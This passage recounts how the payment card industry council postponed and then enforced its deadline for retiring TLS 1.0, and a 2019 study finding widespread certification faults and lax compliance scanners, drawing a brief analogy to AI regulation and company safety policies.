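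In April 2015 the council gave businesses until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on TLS 1.0, the old web encryption that the BEAST attack had broken in 2011. Many were not ready, and in December 2015 the council postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018. It kept to that date, but exempted in-store payment terminals that could be shown to resist the known attacks.

The industry therefore missed its first deadline but met the second, almost seven years after BEAST. That was still two years before the major browsers dropped TLS 1.0 for everyone. The threat of losing card payments, like the European Union's power to withdraw a model, is serious enough to influence a company's plans. The council could still postpone the deadline when too many businesses were late, just as Anthropic could change its policy when the requirements became too demanding. But the council had to postpone it for the whole industry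 at once, and it set a new fixed date.

The deadline did not make every shop follow the rules. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao scanned 1,203 shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification. That figure includes faults under any part of the standard, so it does not show how many sites still used TLS 1.0. The researchers also tested six services that scan shops for compliance, and none fully followed the council's guidelines. Shops choose and pay for these scans, so a service that finds fewer faults may keep customers more easily.
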